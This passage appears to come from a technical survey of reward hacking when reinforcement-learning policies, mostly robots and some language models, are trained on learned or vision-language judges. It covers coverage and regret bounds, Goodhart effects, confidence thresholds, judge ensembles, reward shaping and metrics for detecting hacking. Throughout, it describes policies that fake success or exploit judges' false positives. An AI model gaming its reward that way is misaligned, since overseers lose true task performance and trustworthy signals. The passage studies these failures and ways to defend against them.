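| 0 (before training) | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 34% | 3.4% | 2.51 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 88% | 8.8% | 4.88 | 1.35 |

The judge gives near-misses and successes the same score, so training doesn't change their ratio. Near-misses start out ten times as common as successes and stay that way however hard the policy trains. The true average rises slightly, so the robot appears to be learning. Real training could go worse if near-misses are easier to repeat than successes, or if the agent can collect reward for longer by not finishing, as on Assemble-Nut.

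### When low error is a guarantee

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One of their results limits the gap between the average proxy reward and the average true reward of a policy $\pi$:

$$|J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi)| \le C(\pi)\,\sqrt{L}, \qquad C(\pi) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\left(\frac{p_\pi(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}\right)^2\right]}$$

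$L$ is the judge's mean squared error on its training data. The coverage coefficient $C$ compares how often each output occurs under the policy with how often it occurs in that data. It equals 1 if the frequencies match, and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that are rare in the data. The proof depends only on these frequencies, so the same reasoning applies to a robot's attempts.

In the example, $L$ is 10 × 16 / 1,000 = 0.16, and its square root is 0.4. A policy that produces only near-misses makes them 100 times as common as in the recordings, so $C$ is 10 and the limit is 4, which equals the judge's real error on that policy. If near-misses made up 10% of attempts, $C$ would be about 1.35 and the limit would be 0.54, while the real error would be 0.4.

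The guarantee holds only if everything the policy does appears somewhere in the data. Otherwise $C$ is infinite, and low error on the recordings does not limit the reward's error during training. A robot that starts from random behaviour easily breaks this condition if its reward was learned only from expert demonstrations.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, limit a different quantity, the regret. This is how much worse the policy trained on the judge's reward $r$ does than one trained on the true reward $h$, counting the penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

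$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\sup_{t\in[0,1]}\left\lVert\frac{d\pi_{r_t}}{d\rho}\right\rVert_\infty\right)\text{Var}_\rho(h-r), \qquad r_t = (1-t)\,r + t\,h$$

$\rho$ is the distribution of attempts with correct labels, and $\text{Var}_\rho(h-r)$ is the variance of the judge's error on them. The middle factor measures how much more common any attempt can become under a policy trained on a mixture of the two rewards than it is in the labelled data. The labels therefore have to cover both the attempts that the judge's reward leads to and those that the true reward would lead to. In the example with $\beta = 2$, the formula allows a regret of about 119, but the actual regret is about 2.5, so the formula is more useful for showing what regret depends on than for predicting its size.

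Collecting more labels of the same kind can be an inefficient way to meet this condition. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model with many types of bad output, all rare and all overrated by the judge, where each label corrects the judge's rating of only the output it belongs to. If 100 such types together make up 1% of outputs, their formulas imply with 95% confidence that even 7,100 labels on ordinary outputs would leave at least a tenth of the trained model's outputs bad. This share approaches 100% as the pressure rises. About 1,540 labels would correct the ratings of every type with the same confidence if they came from what the paper calls the envelope, a distribution that starts from the outputs of a model already trained on the faulty judge and gives extra weight to the rare ones.

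In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with ordinary samples did not. GRACE and PROGRESSOR also correct their rewards using the agent's own rollouts, but they treat those rollouts as bad instead of paying an expert to label them. The envelope method needs outputs from a policy that exploits the judge, which could be slow or dangerous to collect on a real robot. It also assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's, which is usually impossible to check in advance.

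### Why true reward can rise before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why some rewards work at first and then fail. It represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a shape with flat sides, and a policy's expected return is a linear function on that shape.

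Suppose an agent spends a share $x$ of its time finishing tasks, a share $y$ holding a pose that looks like success, and the rest idle. The true reward is $x$, but the proxy is $x + 2y$. If the agent starts idle and raises the proxy by the steepest path, both shares grow, $y$ twice as fast as $x$. The true reward therefore rises too, until no idle time is left at $x = 1/3$ and $y = 2/3$. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by replacing work with posing. By the time it does nothing but pose, the proxy has risen from 1.67 to 2 and the true reward has fallen from 0.33 to 0.

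Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They blended each true reward with another random reward to make proxies of varying quality. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often robots hack model judges. They also derived a rule for stopping training before the drop. In general, stopping early risks giving up progress when no drop would have come.

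### Why accuracy still predicts success

More accurate versions of RoboReward's judge trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. This is compatible with the theory, because a version that makes fewer errors overall probably also has fewer that a policy can exploit, and accuracy on recordings is informative while the policy behaves much as the recorded robots did. But a correlation among judges doesn't show that the best one is safe under long training.

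*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives an example from traffic control. Among ordinary human drivers, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes, so speed seems like a good proxy. But a policy that optimises speed can earn less true reward than typical human driving.

How well a reward works also depends on the policy's current skill. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copy a partly trained policy, train each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, then compare the copies on the real task. On a simulated cabinet task, the ranking of rewards was unreliable while the policy was weak but became stable later. Training from the start on the reward most faithful to the task gave a final success score of 0.022, while starting with a cruder reward that gave more frequent feedback, then switching, gave 0.163. Results varied widely between runs, and the best time to switch depended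 on the set of candidates. Short trials test a reward on behaviour it has helped to produce, which tests on recordings can't do, but they add a training run for every candidate at every checkpoint. They can also miss exploits that take longer to learn.

### Where the error enters

A reward can be bad because the demonstrations leave the goal ambiguous, because the judge model misidentifies what happened in the attempt, or because its verdict is converted into a number incorrectly. Each problem needs a different fix.

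In the PickPlace-Can demonstrations, the expert always chose the right container, so an instruction that allowed any container fitted them perfectly. More accurate perception would not have stopped the judge from rewarding the wrong container; that required examples of the mistake or a more precise instruction. When Gemini mistook a missed grasp of a handle for a successful one, the goal was clear but the perception was wrong, so a better camera angle or a stronger model might have helped. In the bi-level method's humanoid run, the VLM's feedback called for a slight forward lean, but the LLM wrote code that measured rotation speed instead, an error that better perception of the robot's posture would not have corrected.

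Asking the judge to describe the attempt can help identify why the reward failed. If the description is wrong, the judge has misperceived the attempt or invented details it couldn't see. If the description is right but the reward doesn't follow from it, the fault is in the conversion to a reward. If both are right and the behaviour is still unwanted, the stated goal is probably incomplete.

### Checking the evidence with tools

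Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, built a judge that gathers more evidence before it gives a reward. They used it to train video generators that predict what a robot will do, not to train robots. Like D&A, the judge first describes the video without using the instruction. It then lists the task's requirements, re-examines doubtful frames, and uses one tool that tracks moving points and another that measures how surprising the motion is.

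The test set had 60 clips that deserved no reward and 20 that showed real progress. When ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro scored the clips directly, it gave some reward to 50 of those 60. With all the extra checks, it still rewarded 48. Adding a final rule that sets the reward to zero when the task has failed, or when the video doesn't show the essential evidence, cut this to 0. With a Qwen model, the same rule cut the number from 51 to 3.

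The scoring formula explains why the rule mattered so much:

$$R = (0.7\,T + 0.2\,P + 0.1\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P)$$

$T$ measures task completion, $P$ physical plausibility and $V$ image quality. A complete failure with natural motion and a clear picture has $T = 0$ and $P = V = 1$, so it gets a reward of 0.3. A partial success with major physical defects ($T = 0.45$, $P = 0.25$, $V = 1$) gets 0.29. A judge that recognised the failure would therefore still have rewarded it slightly more than the partial success. The final rule also triggers another look at the video in doubtful cases, so some of the improvement may come from better perception.

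The tools made a smaller difference. With the zero rule in place, removing either tool led Doubao to wrongly reward 5 or 6 of the 60 clips. The test probably overstates the system's performance, because Li and colleagues developed it on the same clips and an automatic process supplied the correct labels. They did not measure its running cost, which is likely to be high because each video requires many model calls.

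### Stricter thresholds and several judges

An easier defence is to count an attempt as a success only when the judge is confident. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved a robot policy with 500 imagined attempts per task in each round, generated by a learned video simulator. They used a small VLM to select which attempts the policy should imitate. When tested with plain yes-or-no answers on 40 attempts labelled by people, the VLM classed 23 as successes, but 8 of those were failures. The team therefore accepted an attempt only if the VLM's probability of "yes" was above 0.8, and they report that false positives fell substantially.

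The threshold also makes the judge reject more real successes. This mattered less in VLAW because imagined attempts are easy to generate. After two rounds, average success on five real tasks had risen from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% when the policy imitated only successful real attempts. Guo and colleagues did not train a policy without the threshold, so its contribution to this result is unknown. A threshold also can't stop errors that the judge makes confidently, and a policy under stronger optimization pressure could learn to trigger them.

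Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges each wrongly pass 10% of failures, and their errors are independent, a majority vote passes only 2.8%. If they all make the same errors, it still passes 10%. Judges trained on similar data probably fall between these two rates, and training an agent on their votes would favour the failures that at least two of them wrongly pass.

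Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this defence in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, where they trained language models to write code for short physics animations. Three VLMs voted on each video during training, and a fourth evaluated the results. After reinforcement learning, the fourth VLM passed 11.1% of the smaller model's animations, up from 4.4%. Its agreement with human judgements was 88.2% before reinforcement learning and 88.7% after, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence against reward hacking.

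This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the evaluator rejected nearly nine in ten animations, and a judge that rejected everything might agree with people about as often. The share of passed animations that people also accepted would be more informative. The fourth judge was an older model from the same family as one of the three training judges, so it may share some of their errors. The human checks took about 30 hours per model. The main experiments did not compare voting among several judges with using a single judge.

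### Rewarding changes in potential

Potential-based reward shaping limits what a judge's errors can do, even if the judge is often wrong. It keeps the true reward $R$ for success and adds a bonus based on a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how promising a state is:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the judge wrongly assigns a potential of 0.8 to a gripper hovering beside a can. With $\gamma = 0.99$, moving there from a state with a potential of 0.2 earns a bonus of 0.592. Staying there earns a bonus of −0.008 per step, whereas SOLE-R1 would reward the position at every step. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, the discounted bonuses add up to the same total for every policy from a given starting state, so the best policy is the same with or without them.

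*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) learned the potential from a small VLM's comparisons of image pairs, much as RL-VLM-F learns a reward. On the drawer and door tasks, the VLM's labels were only 48% and 49% accurate, no better than always choosing the same image. Agents with this shaping still did slightly better than with the success reward alone. Adding RL-VLM-F's learned reward directly made agents worse on several tasks. In a separate test on the door task, agents still learned when every label was wrong, but labels had to be about 60% accurate before they clearly sped up learning.

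Shaping needs a reliable signal of true success, which many of the systems here lack. If a VLM supplies that signal too, shaping preserves whatever policy best exploits the VLM's false positives. The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, not how long an agent takes to find it, so bad labels can still slow early learning.

### Measuring the gap during training

A rising proxy reward can't reveal reward hacking by itself. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with the verdicts of a stronger judge. They trained models that answer questions about images, not robots, mainly on deciding whether to answer a question or refuse it as unsafe. They use four measures:

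- The reward hacking rate is the share of answers after training that the stronger judge classes as hacking.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but only among answers whose proxy reward is higher than that of the model before reinforcement learning.
- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in quality, as scored by the stronger judge from 0 to 10.
- The worse rate is the share of answers whose quality fell.

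Suppose 40 of 100 answers are hacks, and 30 of those hacks are among the 50 answers whose proxy reward rose. The hacking rate is 40%, but the newly rewarded failure rate is 60%, so hacks are overrepresented among the answers whose reward rose. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in several settings and concluded that training creates new failures. The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it also counts answers that were already hacks before training if their reward rises.

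Researchers trained models of four sizes on three rewards. The first scored only the form of the answer and favoured refusals, the second also compared keywords with a reference answer, and the third also checked whether the answer mentioned the right visual details.

| Parameters | Hacking rate, form only | With reference answer | With visual keywords too | Worse rate, with reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
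| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% |

Larger models hacked less, but the largest still gave worse answers 54.9% of the time after training on form alone. Adding the reference answer raised average quality at every size, even though at least a quarter of answers got worse. The visual keywords increased hacking, probably because a model can mention an object without using what the image shows.

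In a separate test on charts, a VLM checked the visual evidence instead, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The same VLM was the stronger judge, so the improvement may partly reflect training on the evaluator's own preferences. It also belongs to the same family as the trained models, and people did not check its verdicts on a large scale.

For a robot, a person can measure the gap by reviewing a random sample of the attempts that the judge rewarded, and repeating this as the policy changes. If 20% of the rewarded attempts are failures, a sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one. If only 5% are failures, the chance drops to 64%, and reaching 95% takes a sample of about 60. This review won't find successes that the judge missed, but it focuses the effort on false positives, which training reinforces.
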